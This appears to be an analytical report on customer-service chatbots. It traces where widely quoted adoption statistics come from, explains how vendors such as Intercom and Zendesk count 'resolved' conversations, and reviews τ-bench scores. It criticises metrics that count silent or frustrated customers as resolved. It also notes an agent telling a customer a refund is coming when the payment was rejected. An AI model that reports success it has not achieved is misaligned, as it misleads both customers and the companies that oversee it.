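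The strongest result, from Gartner, is that 87% of customers consider it essential to be able to reach a human when companies use generative AI in customer service. Gartner also found that 50% thought such AI made their interactions easier, so some of the people who insist on this option must like the AI well enough but want a person available if it fails. Customers who were unwilling to deal with AI most often said that being able to switch to a person might change their minds. In Salesforce's survey, 77% of companies with customer-facing AI said they let customers ask for a human representative at any point, so almost a quarter may not.

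The 7% is close to an older result. In a survey that Gartner (2023) ran from December 2022 to February 2023, 8% of customers had used a chatbot in their most recent service interaction, and only a quarter of those said they would use it again. Gartner gives the sample as 497 customers. If that was everyone it surveyed, only about 40 had used a chatbot, and the margin of error on the 8% was more than two points either way, so the difference from 7% could be chance. But 40 people are far too few to support the success rates Gartner also published for different kinds of problem, which ranged from 17% for billing disputes to 58% for returns and cancellations. The 497 may therefore have been the chatbot users within a larger survey.

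Customers can also use a chatbot without knowing it. Email is among the leading channels for AI agents in Salesforce's survey, and only a little over half of companies with customer-facing AI say they take steps to make clear that AI is involved. Someone who received a helpful email from an AI agent might well report having written to a person. The 7% figure would then understate how often software answers customers, though it is hard to say by how much.

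Even if the 7% figure is exactly right, more than half of service departments could have customer-facing AI, because most of their customers may still phone.

### The 37% who used a bank's chatbot

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2023 review of bank chatbots gives a much higher figure for customers, with more than 98 million people, or about 37% of the US population, using a bank's chatbot in 2022. It also reports that all ten of the largest commercial banks had one. The finding about banks comes from the agency's own review of the market, but the customer figure does not.

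The CFPB's endnotes cite an article by Insider Intelligence, a forecasting company that now publishes as EMARKETER, as the source of the 37%. The article, *Bank of America adds a human touch to its virtual assistant, Erica*, appeared on 14 December 2022, before the year the figure covers had ended. The figure is an estimate from a model. According to the notes to EMARKETER's *Bank Chatbot Users* (2024), the company combines surveys and web traffic data from other organisations with past trends and population data.

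"Of the U.S. population" is also a mistake, because the percentage is right only for adults. The country had about 333 million people in 2022, and 98 million is 29% of that. EMARKETER's *Conversational AI use expands, presents opportunities*, which covers voice assistants, reports that 123.5 million people were close to 47% of American adults in 2022. That implies about 263 million adults, and 98 million is 37% of them.

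EMARKETER counts an adult as a user after one exchange with their bank's chatbot in a calendar year, whether for information or customer service, so asking once for an account balance is enough. The definition excludes chatbots that only follow a script or a menu. The CFPB includes those in its review and says much of the industry uses them. If the 2022 estimate used the same definition as the 2024 one, the share of adults who used any kind of bank chatbot would have been higher than 37%.

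This figure covers a whole year, which explains most of the difference between it and Gartner's. If every contact with a bank had a 7% chance of involving its chatbot, a customer with six contacts in a year would have a 35% chance of using the chatbot at least once, and one with seven would have a 40% chance. Real use is less even, because some people consult a chatbot every week and others never do, so it would take more contacts to reach 37% of customers. Still, a chatbot can reach more than a third of adults over a year even if it is involved in only a small share of contacts.

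A survey of customers gives a lower figure than the forecast. EMARKETER's *Banking chatbots and virtual assistants face higher consumer expectations due to ChatGPT buzz* reports that the research firm Corporate Insight asked 3,300 users of credit card apps in October 2023, and 24% had used a virtual assistant in the past six months, up from 4% in October 2019. The survey covered half the period in the forecast, which would lower the figure, but people who use their card issuer's app are probably more likely than other adults to come across its chatbot, which would raise it. The 24% suggests that the forecast of 37% was somewhat high but doesn't refute it.

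Banks' own counts of chatbot users also depend on the period covered. By October 2022, nearly 32 million customers had used Bank of America's Erica at some point since its launch in 2018. At the end of 2023, Erica had 18.5 million active users.

*Beyond Chatbots*, from the research and advisory firm Forrester, reports that in March 2026, 31% of consumers in the US, Canada and the UK used conversational AI for at least some questions about their personal finances, and that "24% of them" did so through tools outside their bank. Taken literally, that is about 7% of all consumers, and most users would be relying on their bank's own chatbot. Gartner found the reverse for customer service in general. If Forrester meant 24% of all consumers, far more users would be relying on outside tools than on their bank's chatbot, in line with Gartner's finding.

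## Where do the most quoted adoption shares come from?

Salesforce, Roland Berger and Gartner publish a sample and a date with their survey results, but many of the percentages on vendors' statistics pages have neither. Five figures recur often. Only one, Gartner's 54%, is a measured share of organisations with a customer-facing chatbot, and it is based on 27 of 50 survey respondents. Another includes companies that planned to get a chatbot as well as those that had one, and two are forecasts. The last is probably a breakdown of chatbot users by industry that later writers mistook for adoption rates.

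### Real estate 28%, finance 5%

Outgrow's *Chatbot Statistics* lists the five industries "profiting" most from chatbots as real estate (28%), travel (16%), education (14%), healthcare (10%) and finance (5%). Outgrow, which sells a tool for building chatbots, doesn't explain what these are percentages of. It cites ten other web pages, most of them also collections of chatbot statistics, but no survey.

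REVE Chat's page, one of those ten, lists the same industries in the same order and credits Service Bell, whose page is also among the ten. Dashly's *The 36 key Chatbot statistics* describes the industries as "using" chatbots instead of profiting from them, and credits Chatbots Life, an online publication about chatbots. The credits lead no further, and there is no original study to consult.

The wording has kept changing. Cherniak, in *Chatbot Statistics*, a page that the chatbot developer Master of Code updated in December 2025, writes that these industries "profit notably". A month later, Klawitter (2026), in *Chatbot Statistics*, presented the numbers as adoption rates, with real estate at "28% adoption" and travel at 11%. Klawitter credits Outgrow, which lists travel at 16%. The 11% is most likely a typo, because Klawitter still ranks travel second, above education at 14%. The page shows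 haste elsewhere too, as its list of top chatbot statistics opens with a paragraph about how the site ranks marketing agencies.

The five percentages look more like shares of one group of chatbot users, divided by industry, than adoption rates within each industry. They add up to 73%, which would leave 27% for all other industries, although five separate adoption rates could also happen to have that sum. In December 2025 only 24% of American firms in real estate, rental and leasing used AI for any purpose, so it is hard to believe that 28% had chatbots several years earlier, even if some had scripted menus that they wouldn't call AI. Finance, which is near the top in official counts, would also have the lowest adoption rate of the five.

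If the list is a breakdown, it doesn't seem to cover the whole market. WotNot reproduces a breakdown of chatbot revenue by the market research firm Grand View Research. Its sectors add up to 100%, with retail at 30%, banking, finance and insurance at 21.5%, healthcare at 15.5% and travel at 11.5%. Finance's share is more than four times what it is in Outgrow's list. Outgrow also reports that 38.9% of companies with chatbots are in IT software and services. Added to the list's 73%, that makes almost 112%, so the list and this figure can't describe the same group of companies. The list could be a breakdown of one vendor's customers, many of them estate agents, but that is a guess.

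Other numbers on these pages changed in the same way, and the change is easier to prove. Cherniak writes that companies with fewer than 250 employees make up around 40% of all businesses that use chatbots. Klawitter, crediting Master of Code, writes that 40% of such companies use chatbots. These claims are very different because nearly all companies are small. In the United States, 0.9% of firms have 250 or more employees. Even if every one of those firms had a chatbot and smaller firms made up 40% of all users, only about 0.6% of smaller firms would have one.

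Outgrow also reports that 58% of the companies that turn to chatbots sell to other businesses, which leaves 42% that sell to consumers. Cherniak instead reports that 58% of companies that sell to businesses have chatbots on their websites, against 42% of those that sell to consumers. Conferbot also presents the two figures as adoption rates. Two real adoption rates would add up to exactly 100% only by coincidence. Klawitter gives them as 60% and 42%, so readers of that page couldn't spot the problem by adding them up.

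Adoption rates differ widely among the pages that do list them by industry. Conferbot gives 62% for finance and 45% for healthcare, and credits "various industry reports". Thunderbit's *AI Chatbots Stats and Numbers in 2026* gives 72% and 68%. A reader looking for the share of financial firms with a chatbot could find 5%, 62% or 72%.

### The 80% that wanted chatbots by 2020

The claim that 80% of businesses "want" chatbots by 2020 comes from *Can Virtual Experiences Replace Reality?* by Oracle, which sells software for marketing, sales and customer service. Oracle worked with the research company Coleman Parkes, which surveyed 800 senior marketing and sales executives in October 2016. The 80% combines the 36% who said they had already implemented chatbots and the 44% who planned to do so by 2020. The other 20% had no plans. Among the 267 respondents in online retail, the combined share was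 76%.

The executives came from France, the Netherlands, South Africa and the UK, and worked in online retail, telecommunications, or manufacturing and high-tech engineering. None worked for a bank, an airline or a public body. Oracle also asked them about technologies for marketing and sales, so a chatbot that recommended products would have counted the same as one that handled returns.

Even the 36% is doubtful. In answer to the same question, 25% of the online retail respondents said they had already implemented drones, and 29% said they had implemented virtual reality. Very few online shops can have been using drones in 2016. Some respondents may have counted trials, or technology they had only discussed with a supplier. The survey took place six months after Facebook opened Messenger to chatbots, and respondents may have counted chatbots just as loosely.

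Oracle's publicity was the first to overstate the result. On 8 December 2016, ITWeb (2016) carried an announcement of the research in which four in five brands "will deliver customer service via chatbots". This presented a plan as a certainty and marketing as customer service. PYMNTS's *2020 Could Be The Year Of The Chatbot, According to Business Leaders* was worded more carefully and included both companies that already had chatbots and those that planned to have them.

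Later copies omit or change parts of the original claim. OpenSense Labs' *5 Most Useful Chatbot Marketing Trends in 2019* says 80% of businesses were "planning to use" chatbots, without mentioning that the figure included companies that said they already had them. HappyFox's *30 Chatbot Statistics 2026* changes the date to 2021 and credits Business Insider. Cherniak repeats both the 80% and the 76% without a year, so readers can't tell that the deadline for those plans passed long ago.

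Far fewer than 80% of businesses had a chatbot by 2020. Eurostat's figure for EU enterprises with at least ten employees was 2% that year. *An Empirical Assessment of Security and Privacy Risks of Web based-Chatbots* (2022) reports finding chatbots on 13,515 of the million most popular websites, or about 1.4%. The rate was 2.31% among the top 100,000 and 0.37% among those ranked between 700,000 and 800,000.

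The million are websites, not companies, and many may have no customers to serve. A search of web pages would also tend to miss chatbots in apps or behind a login. The 800 executives in Oracle's survey came from only three industries, so they can't represent "businesses" in general. They may still have carried out their plans, since they probably worked for much larger companies than average.

### 85% without a human, and 95% with AI

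Gartner's forecast was originally about self-service. As Digital Leadership Associates quote it, Gartner predicted in 2011 that by 2020 customers would manage 85% of their relationships with a company without dealing with a human. Craig Bailey, a blogger who saw the claim in a post by the marketing software company HubSpot, traced it to a brochure for a 2011 Gartner event. It is unclear how Gartner arrived at 85%.

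The earliest dated copy, The Mighty Copywriter's blog post *In the Year 2020* (5 May 2011), differs from the version about customers. It predicts that corporate buyers will manage 85% of their supplier relationships without a salesperson, which would be a forecast about how companies buy from each other, not about customer service. Most later copies match the version about customers, so The Mighty Copywriter probably adapted it for a marketing audience.

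Neither version mentions chatbots. A customer who renews a policy on an insurer's website or withdraws money from a cash machine is managing the relationship without a human. By that definition, 85% by 2020 may have been close for some banks, though it is unclear how anyone would measure a percentage of a relationship. *Customer Service in the Digital Age* (Banerjee, 2014) still connected the forecast with self-service tools in general.

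By 2019 the forecast had become one about chatbots. According to ClickZ's *The state of the chatbot market in 2019*, Gartner predicted in 2016 that chatbots would power 85% of all customer service interactions by 2020. ClickZ's version dates the prediction to a different year, replaces self-service with chatbots, and refers to interactions instead of relationships.

The later date of 2027 may have come from a page that someone updated without changing the forecast. BotPenguin's *Chatbot Trends 2019*, last updated in December 2022, predicts that chatbots will handle 85% of customer interactions "in the next five years", which means 2027 if counted from the update. Or writers may have confused the old forecast with a real one for 2027, in which Gartner expected chatbots to become the main customer service channel at about a quarter of organisations.

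Gartner's later forecasts are incompatible with the chatbot version. Gartner (2015) expected a third of service interactions still to need a human in 2017. Gartner (2018) predicted that 25% of customer service operations would integrate chatbots or virtual assistants across their channels by 2020, up from less than 2% in 2017. Chatbots could hardly have powered 85% of all interactions if three-quarters of operations had not integrated them. In the same 2018 announcement, a Gartner executive said that more than half of organisations had already invested in virtual assistants. Gartner's adoption figure for roughly the same period was therefore under 2% or over 50%, depending on whether it counted operations that had integrated the technology across their channels or organisations that had invested in it.

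Gartner also made forecasts for 2022, two years after the 85% was due. CMO's *Gartner* reports that it expected self-service to grow from 48% of interactions in 2017 to 64% in 2022, with a human still involved in 44% of all interactions, which would leave 56% without one. Gartner also expected that by 2020 companies would abandon 40% of the bots they were launching at the time of the forecast. In 2022, Gartner estimated that AI automated 1.6% of the interactions that contact centre staff would otherwise handle.

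The forecast that AI would power 95% of customer interactions by 2025 is harder to trace. Writers commonly attribute it to Servion, a contact centre technology company, but Klawitter credits Master of Code, another vendor, and that citation leads only to a statistics page. Klawitter still described the forecast as "expected" in January 2026.

Whether the forecast came true depends on what "powered by AI" means. Some large companies may come close to 95% if it counts software that directs phone calls to the right department. If the AI has to hold the conversation, 95% is far too high, since only 7% of customers in Gartner's 2026 survey had used a company's chatbot or digital assistant in their latest service interaction. Klawitter uses "powered" and "assisted" interchangeably.

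### Gartner's 54%

In an online survey in January and February 2022, 54% of respondents were using some form of chatbot, virtual customer assistant or other conversational AI platform for customer-facing applications. Gartner (2022) published this figure on 27 July 2022, together with the forecast for 2027. The figure is close to what most readers want to know, because it covers current use rather than plans and excludes tools that only help staff.

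Gartner's 54% comes from only 50 respondents, so it represents 27 people. If they had been a random sample, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points, giving a range from 40% to 68%. The survey was about customer service and support, so the respondents can't represent firms without a service department. Gartner didn't say in its announcement how large their companies were or how it found them.

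Gartner gave the sample size in the same sentence as the result, but within a week the result was being repeated without it. On 3 August, Bouwer (2022), in *Gartner*, wrote that 54% of organisations already used some kind of chatbot for customer contact. CXM Today also gave the figure as "54 percent of organizations today". Readers of either article would assume a far larger study. Roland Berger's later survey reports the same percentage by coincidence, and its figure counts all uses of AI in customer service.

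In the announcement, Gartner analyst Uma Challa warned that comparing a chatbot's performance with that of other companies' chatbots can be misleading, because chatbots vary so much in type, design and complexity. The same warning applies to many statistics pages.

### The forecast for 2026

On 31 August 2022, Gartner (2022) predicted that in 2026 companies would automate one in ten agent interactions, up from an estimated 1.6%, and that conversational AI would cut contact centres' labour costs by $80 billion. Agents here are human employees, and Gartner estimated that there were about 17 million worldwide.

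The one-in-ten target counts partial automation, so it is less ambitious than it sounds. If a voice system asks for a caller's name, policy number and reason for calling before an employee takes over, Gartner treats part of the interaction as automated, even though the customer still speaks to a person. Gartner estimates that this can save up to a third of the time an employee would normally spend.

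The $80 billion is hard to reconcile with this. If chatbots handled one in ten interactions completely, they would do the work of about 1.7 million agents and would have to save about $47,000 for each. That may be reasonable for an agent in the United States, but it is much too high as a world average, since many agents work in countries such as India and the Philippines. If each automated interaction saved only a third of the usual time, the figure would rise to about $141,000 for each full-time agent's work. Gartner also expected AI to make the remaining agents more efficient, so the total may include those savings, but the announcement doesn't break it down.

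Gartner expected only gradual adoption in the first two years, because the market was split among many vendors and the systems were complex to deploy. It estimated integration at $1,000 to $1,500 per conversational AI agent, though some organisations reported up to $2,000. It expected early adopters to be mostly organisations with at least 2,500 agents and the budget for the technical work.

Now that 2026 is nearly over, the prediction about automation looks possible, though the available surveys don't settle it. Gartner's customer surveys put chatbot use at 8% in the winter of 2022–23 and 7% in 2026. Both figures are close to the predicted one in ten, but the first came only months after Gartner estimated that AI automated 1.6% of agent interactions, so the two measures are clearly not interchangeable. Customers may use a chatbot for something they would never have phoned about, and a customer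 who gives a policy number to a voice system will probably remember the contact as a phone call. Reported chatbot use has stayed level, while Gartner's forecast required automation to grow about sixfold, so most of that growth would have had to come from automation that customers don't notice or don't call a chatbot.

Voice systems are the most likely place for it. In August 2026, however, Gartner (2026) was urging service leaders to invest in voice assistants, partly because many customers may bypass companies' digital channels.

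The saving looks more doubtful. Gartner (2025) predicted that by 2027 half of the organisations that expected AI to reduce their service workforce significantly would drop those plans. Gartner (2026) predicted in January that by 2030 generative AI would cost more than $3 per resolved issue, which is more than many offshore human agents cost. These are forecasts too, so they can't show how much companies saved in 2026, but their pessimism suggests that Gartner no longer expected $80 billion in savings that year.

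Vendors kept quoting the old forecast. Knowmax's *The $80 Billion Wake-Up*, updated in May 2026, correctly calls it a projection and adds that it depends on the AI working. CallSphere's *Contact Center AI* wrongly dates it to January 2026 and wrongly calls it "a measurement of savings already accumulating". Gartner published the warning about rising AI costs that month, not the forecast.

### Five questions for any percentage

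A list of chatbot statistics on Cherniak's page also includes the claim that more than 90% of car dealerships in North America "now feature chat support on ...". Readers could easily quote this as an adoption share. They can judge how much the figure supports by asking five questions.

1. **What is it a percentage of?** Here it is dealerships, so the group is at least clear. It would be a different claim if 90% of the dealers who use some vendor's software had chat, or if 90% of customers had used it.
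2. **What are they doing?** They offer "chat support", which may mean an employee typing replies. Cherniak makes a similar substitution for estate agents, where the statistic is that 28% have live chat. Even a real chatbot might only collect phone numbers for the sales team.
3. **When?** "Now" could mean December 2025, when Master of Code updated the page, or the unknown year of an older source. Zendesk's figures from 2022 reappeared as 2026 trends, so the date of a page is not enough.
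4. **Who asked, and whom did they ask?** Cherniak names no survey beside the figure. A company that sells chat software to dealers might have asked its own customers, while someone who checked a random sample of dealers' websites could get a much lower number.
5. **Did someone measure it, or forecast it?** The sentence is in the present tense, which suggests a measurement. But CallSphere also used the present tense for the $80 billion, so only the original source can settle it.

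## How many customers' problems do chatbots solve?

Chatbot sellers and their clients mostly report that chatbots resolve between about 30% and 80% of conversations. These figures usually count a conversation as resolved if the customer stopped replying, so the share of problems solved is probably lower. People who work in customer service estimated that AI resolved 30% of cases in 2025. In tests with simulated customers, the best AI agents of late 2026 completed nearly all the telecoms tasks but only about half the banking tasks.

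### One chatbot, four percentages

Suppose a company's chatbot has 10,000 conversations in a month. It passes 3,000 of them to employees and handles the other 7,000 alone. Of those 7,000 customers, 1,500 give up and 1,000 come back with the same problem within a week. The chatbot solves the problem for the remaining 4,500, but only 2,000 of them say so.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
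| Containment | 7,000 of 10,000 chatbot conversations | 70% |
| Resolution | 4,500 of 10,000 chatbot conversations | 45% |
| Confirmed resolution | 2,000 of 10,000 chatbot conversations | 20% |
| Deflection, if another 10,000 customers went straight to staff | 7,000 of 20,000 contacts | 35% |

The deflection rate is half the containment rate here because its denominator also includes customers who never used the chatbot. It still overstates how many customers the chatbot diverted from employees, since some of the 7,000 would never have contacted one.

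Containment is easy to calculate because the chatbot's log shows which conversations went to a person. To calculate resolution, the company has to find out what happened to the 7,000 customers afterwards. It knows about the 2,000 who confirmed a solution and may be able to trace the 1,000 who came back. The other 4,000 never contacted the company again. In this example, 2,500 of them were satisfied and 1,500 were not, but the company can't tell which. From its own records, it could only say that the resolution rate was between 20% and 60%.

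### What sellers do with silence

Intercom, which sells a customer service chatbot called Fin, counts a problem as resolved if the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help. Sher explains in *Fin AI Agent outcomes* that Intercom calls this an "assumed" resolution, as opposed to a "confirmed" one, where the customer replies to an answer with something like "Ok thanks". The problem therefore counts as resolved even if the customer leaves in frustration, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands the conversation to a person first. Intercom deducts the resolution if the customer later asks for more help in the same conversation.

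By this rule, the chatbot in the example would have a resolution rate between 60% and 70% if it gave every customer an answer. The exact figure would depend on how many of the 1,000 returning customers reopened the old conversation instead of phoning or starting a new one.

Intercom counts a conversation as abandoned, not resolved, if Fin's last message was a clarifying question and the customer never replied. But a conversation can still count as resolved if the customer asks for a person and then doesn't supply the details that Fin has been set up to collect first. It can also count as resolved if an employee takes over after Fin has answered, provided the customer hasn't asked for more help. In February 2025, bosbeest complained about this last rule in a post on Intercom's user forum, *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, saying that Intercom was billing conversations as resolutions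 when employees at bosbeest's company had stepped in to correct wrong answers before customers could ask for a person.

Microsoft similarly counts a session that times out as "resolved implied" in chatbots that run on a language model, unless the chatbot was still waiting for the customer's input. A company's developers can also set a tool to record a success automatically, including a "confirmed" one. The waiting period varies between sellers. SparrowDesk, a smaller one, assumes the problem is resolved after 24 hours without a reply.

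Zendesk uses a language model to check from the conversation whether the chatbot solved the customer's problem, and conversations that fail don't count as resolved, according to its *About automated resolutions for AI agents*. Zendesk's *Resolution is the only customer service outcome that matters* adds that a customer who returns about the same issue within 72 hours isn't counted twice. The model's check is stricter than counting a problem as solved when the customer stops replying, because it can detect an irrelevant answer. But it relies only on the text, so a conversation can pass if the chatbot correctly explains how to restart a router and the router still doesn't work.

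An AI agent that takes actions can also fail without the customer noticing. A customer who reads that a refund is on its way will probably leave satisfied, even if the payment system rejected it. To catch this, a company has to compare the chatbot's conversations with its payment records.

Sellers can also miss customers who return through another channel. In August 2026, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, by evidueMaker, asked Intercom's users whether they had checked Fin's resolutions against their email or phone records. evidueMaker was considering selling an audit service, and so had an interest in finding a problem. Nobody replied with a measured rate. One user, whose company has about 2,000 conversations a month, had done a few audits and typically found only a handful of resolutions where the customer was still struggling. That user mostly blamed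 customers for not following Fin's directions or not liking a correct answer. Those customers still had their problem, though, and such audits can easily miss people who left without complaining.

Another Intercom user had asked in May for a report on how many customers make contact again after an assumed resolution. Intercom has since marked that request, *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026), as released. The user also pointed out that a customer may confirm a solution and later find that it didn't work, so even the 20% in the example could be slightly too high.

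The chatbot's design also affects its resolution rate. My AskAI's *What is Autonomous Resolution?* argues that the rate is less trustworthy the harder it is for customers to reach a human. If customers the chatbot failed can't find a way to reach one, the company may log them as resolved. My AskAI sells a chatbot, but the argument is sound, because a company could raise its containment rate just by hiding the button for a human.

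### Higher rates without more solved problems

Both Intercom and Zendesk changed their calculations in mid-2026, and both changes raise the published rate. Intercom stopped counting conversations in which Fin was active but had no chance to answer, such as when the company using Fin had told it to send that topic straight to staff. In Intercom's example, Fin is active in 750 of 1,000 conversations, can answer in 500 and resolves 250. The resolution rate used to be 250 out of 750, or 33%, and is now 250 out of 500, or 50%.

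The new rate is a fair measure of how well Fin does when it has the chance to answer, but a poor measure of how much of a company's work it does. Intercom tracks that with a separate "automation rate", which stays at 25% in the illustration. A company that sends every hard topic to staff could have a high resolution rate and a low automation rate.

Until 18 May 2026, Zendesk's automated resolution rate counted only "verified" resolutions, where further signals confirm a satisfactory outcome. It now also counts "contained" resolutions, where the chatbot handled a request without human involvement or follow-up (Zendesk, *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting*, 2026). Suppose that, in the earlier example, the verified resolutions were exactly the 4,500 solved problems and the contained ones were the 1,500 cases where the customer gave up. The rate would rise from 45% to 60% with no change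 in the chatbot.

Zendesk still bills only for verified resolutions, so it uses a stricter standard for charging clients than for calculating its headline rate. It is also applying the new categories to conversations up to two years old. A manager who compares the 2026 dashboard with a slide saved in 2025 could mistake a higher rate caused by the new formula for better service.

### The rates people report

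The broadest estimate comes from Salesforce's 2025 survey of 6,500 service professionals. Stealth Agents' *AI Chatbot Adoption Rate in Customer Service 2026* reports the result as 30% of service cases resolved by AI, with 50% expected by 2027. These are respondents' estimates, not counts from company records, and many respondents were representatives or technicians who may never see such records. Respondents who did have a figure may have taken it from software that counts a case as resolved when the customer stops replying.

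The 30% is also a share of service cases, while Intercom's rate is a share of the conversations in which its chatbot could answer. For a share of service cases, 30% looks surprisingly high, because only 7% of customers in Gartner's 2026 survey had knowingly used a company's chatbot in their latest service interaction. AI that answers emails or phone calls without customers noticing could explain some of the difference. Some respondents may also have counted cases where AI helped an employee, and Salesforce's sample came from organisations with a service department.

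Stealth Agents also quotes Gartner's forecast that AI agents will resolve 80% of "common" customer service issues by 2029. The forecast leaves out the unusual problems that take employees the longest.

Rates for Fin are much higher than 30%. CallSphere, a rival vendor, gives 67% as the benchmark for support conversations. It calls Intercom's definition conservative, which is hard to accept because the definition includes frustrated customers who leave. In an undated reply in *What is considered a good Fin resolution rate?*, an Intercom support engineer said that a good rate starts at around 30% to 50%. A Support Stack podcast episode reports that the company Pupil Progress raised its rate from 55% to between 75% and 80%, partly by rewriting its help articles in short sections. The company says it made it easy for customers to reach an employee.

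Confirmed resolutions are far less common. One participant in the discussion that bosbeest started thought their company's confirmed resolution rate had risen from 15% to almost 30% after Fin began drawing on past conversations. If rates like these are typical, more than half of the customers counted in a 67% resolution rate would have said nothing.

The bank trial by Stoianov and colleagues offers a better estimate for one narrow topic. The chatbot closed 80.8% of conversations without an operator, and the rate of repeat contact was 28.9%. If both figures are shares of all conversations, between 52% and 71% of conversations involved no operator and no repeat contact. The share is 52% if everyone who came back had been in a conversation the chatbot closed, and 71% if as many of them as possible had already spoken to an operator. Either way, it includes people who gave up and excludes some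 who came back about something else.

### Which problems chatbots solve

Chatbots do best on frequent questions that have a definite answer in the company's records or help pages, and order status is the standard example. L'Oréal's order-tracking agent checks who the shopper is, looks up the tracking data and replies in language the company has approved in advance. PYMNTS reports that L'Oréal aims to automate only 60% of order status requests, which suggests that a large minority involve a problem that tracking data can't settle, such as a missing parcel.

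Questions about how to use software are similar. A consultant who replied to evidueMaker estimated that over half of the cases at busy software companies come from user error or not reading the documentation. The consultant found that Fin was good at pointing people to the right material.

Frequent questions also get the most attention from chatbot builders. For *Customer Service Operations*, Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2025) interviewed staff at BlackBeltHelp, which runs help desks for universities and colleges. Its engineers train a chatbot on the most common requests first and gradually add rarer or more complex ones. The first few dozen topics may cover a large share of conversations, with each later topic adding little. A chatbot that improves quickly at first will therefore probably improve more slowly later.

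Disputes are much harder for chatbots to resolve, because the customer and the company disagree about the facts or about what the rules allow. In Gartner's shaky 2023 figures, chatbots resolved 17% of billing disputes, compared with 58% of returns and cancellations. Companies calculate their resolution rates with different formulas, so comparisons between sectors come mainly from tests that score every chatbot the same way.

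### How τ-bench works

The best known of these tests is τ-bench, which Yao and colleagues developed at Sierra, a company that builds customer service agents. It has 115 tasks set in the imaginary shop from the late parcel example and 50 set at an imaginary airline. In each task, a language model plays the customer, following instructions that the AI agent can't see. One customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. According to her instructions, she is also in debt, sad and very brief.

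The agent talks to this customer, looks things up and makes changes in a database while following the shop's written policy. At the end, a program compares the database with the one correct result. It also checks that the agent's messages contained any information the customer needed, in this case the two amounts of money. The agent passes only if both are right, and its tone isn't scored. The check isn't perfect, since an agent that processes a return without first getting the required "yes" can still pass.

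A company needs an agent that handles the same request correctly every time, so Yao and colleagues run each task repeatedly and report pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. The overall score is the average across tasks. For example, an agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts has a pass^2 of 15/28, or 54%, on that task.

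Pass^k falls quickly as *k* grows. If each attempt succeeds independently 90% of the time, eight in a row succeed only 43% of the time. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o passed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If it had had a 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%. The actual figure is higher because GPT-4o passed some tasks consistently and almost always failed others. Since a customer usually makes only one attempt, the single-attempt score is closer to the share of customers served, while pass^k shows how far a company could trust the agent to work unsupervised.

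### Scores in late 2026

Later versions of the test added telecoms and banking. In the telecoms tasks, the agent gives technical support and the customer must act too, for example by changing a phone's settings when told to. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) added the banking tasks, which replace the short written policy with 698 documents about products, procedures and tools. A task requires about 19 of these documents on average, and some of the agent's tools are mentioned only in the documents, so it has to find them there. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks to freeze a card, but the bank's rules and the card's history require the agent to cancel it.

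| Sector | Best score found | Date | Kolibri-1, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms | 99.1% | November 2026 | 94.7% |
| Retail | 91.9% | May 2026 | 69.9% |
| Airline | – | – | 76.7% |
| Banking | 51.3% | December 2026 | 38.1% |

The best telecoms and banking scores come from Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* and *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, and the best retail score comes from LLM Stats' *Tau2 Retail*. The last column, from LLM Reference's *tau-bench*, gives the scores of a single model, made by the German company Aleph Alpha, in all four sectors. It allows a fairer comparison between sectors, because the best scores belong to different models.

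The telecoms test is now too easy to separate the leading models, and scores on the banking test are rising fast. When Shi and colleagues published the banking test in March 2026, the best agent completed 25.5% of the tasks, and no agent scored above 13.4% on pass^4, the share of tasks completed in all four attempts. Sierra later reported about 63 points of room for improvement, which implies a best score of around 37%. By December, the best score was 51.3%.

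Better search alone would not have achieved this. When Shi and colleagues gave agents exactly the documents they needed, the best agent still completed only about 40% of the tasks. The agents had the right rules but applied them wrongly. A real bank may also have far more than 698 documents, some of them out of date.

Phone calls cause further errors. In early 2026, Yao and colleagues' company, Sierra, tested voice agents on calls with background noise, accents and interruptions. The agents completed between 26% and 38% of the tasks, compared with about 85% for the best text agents. Often the agent misheard one letter of a name or email address, so it couldn't identify the caller or continue.

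Some of the older scores are too low because the tests contained mistakes. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. An agent could handle such a task correctly and still be marked as failing. Sierra has since corrected many tasks, so scores from before and after the corrections are hard to compare.

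### What a simulated customer leaves out

Real people are harder to serve than simulated customers. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in all 165 of the original tasks and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. Agents succeeded more often with the models than with people. The models were too polite and too cooperative. They gave all their details at the start, rarely seemed unsure, and quietly changed course when the agent made a mistake, whereas people tended to push back.

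*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated customers can understate or overstate an agent's success with people. The study used 18 retail tasks, spread evenly from those GPT-4o never completed with a simulated customer to those it always completed, for an average success rate of 50%. With participants in the United States, GPT-4o completed 45.2%. It succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on the tasks it had never completed in simulation, but only 39% of the time on those it had completed three times in five. On the full set of retail tasks, the same agent scored from 67% to 76% depending on which model played the customer.

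Testing with a single simulated customer also misses differences between people. Seshadri and colleagues found that GPT-4o completed 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among participants aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 points, though that comparison included only 22 AAVE speakers. Newer agents may have narrowed these gaps, but we can't tell from their published scores with simulated customers.

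An agent can also pass the database check without giving the customer what they asked for. If the policy forbids a refund, an agent that refuses one passes the task. Participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues could record such an outcome separately from a completed task, and their ratings of the service had little relation to the pass-or-fail score. These participants were still easier to serve than many real customers, because they had written instructions telling them what they wanted and no real order at stake.

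## How much cheaper is a chatbot than a person?

Sellers charge roughly $0.20 to $2 for a chatbot conversation, while a US contact centre spends about $6 on a web chat with an employee and $7 on a phone call. A company saves much less than this difference because it also pays to run and maintain the chatbot, and its staff still have to help the customers the chatbot fails. In the example of 10,000 conversations, assuming plausible costs, the saving is 45% if every contained conversation counts as a success. It falls to 12% if the company compares costs per solved problem and allows for staff getting the harder cases.

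### What a person costs

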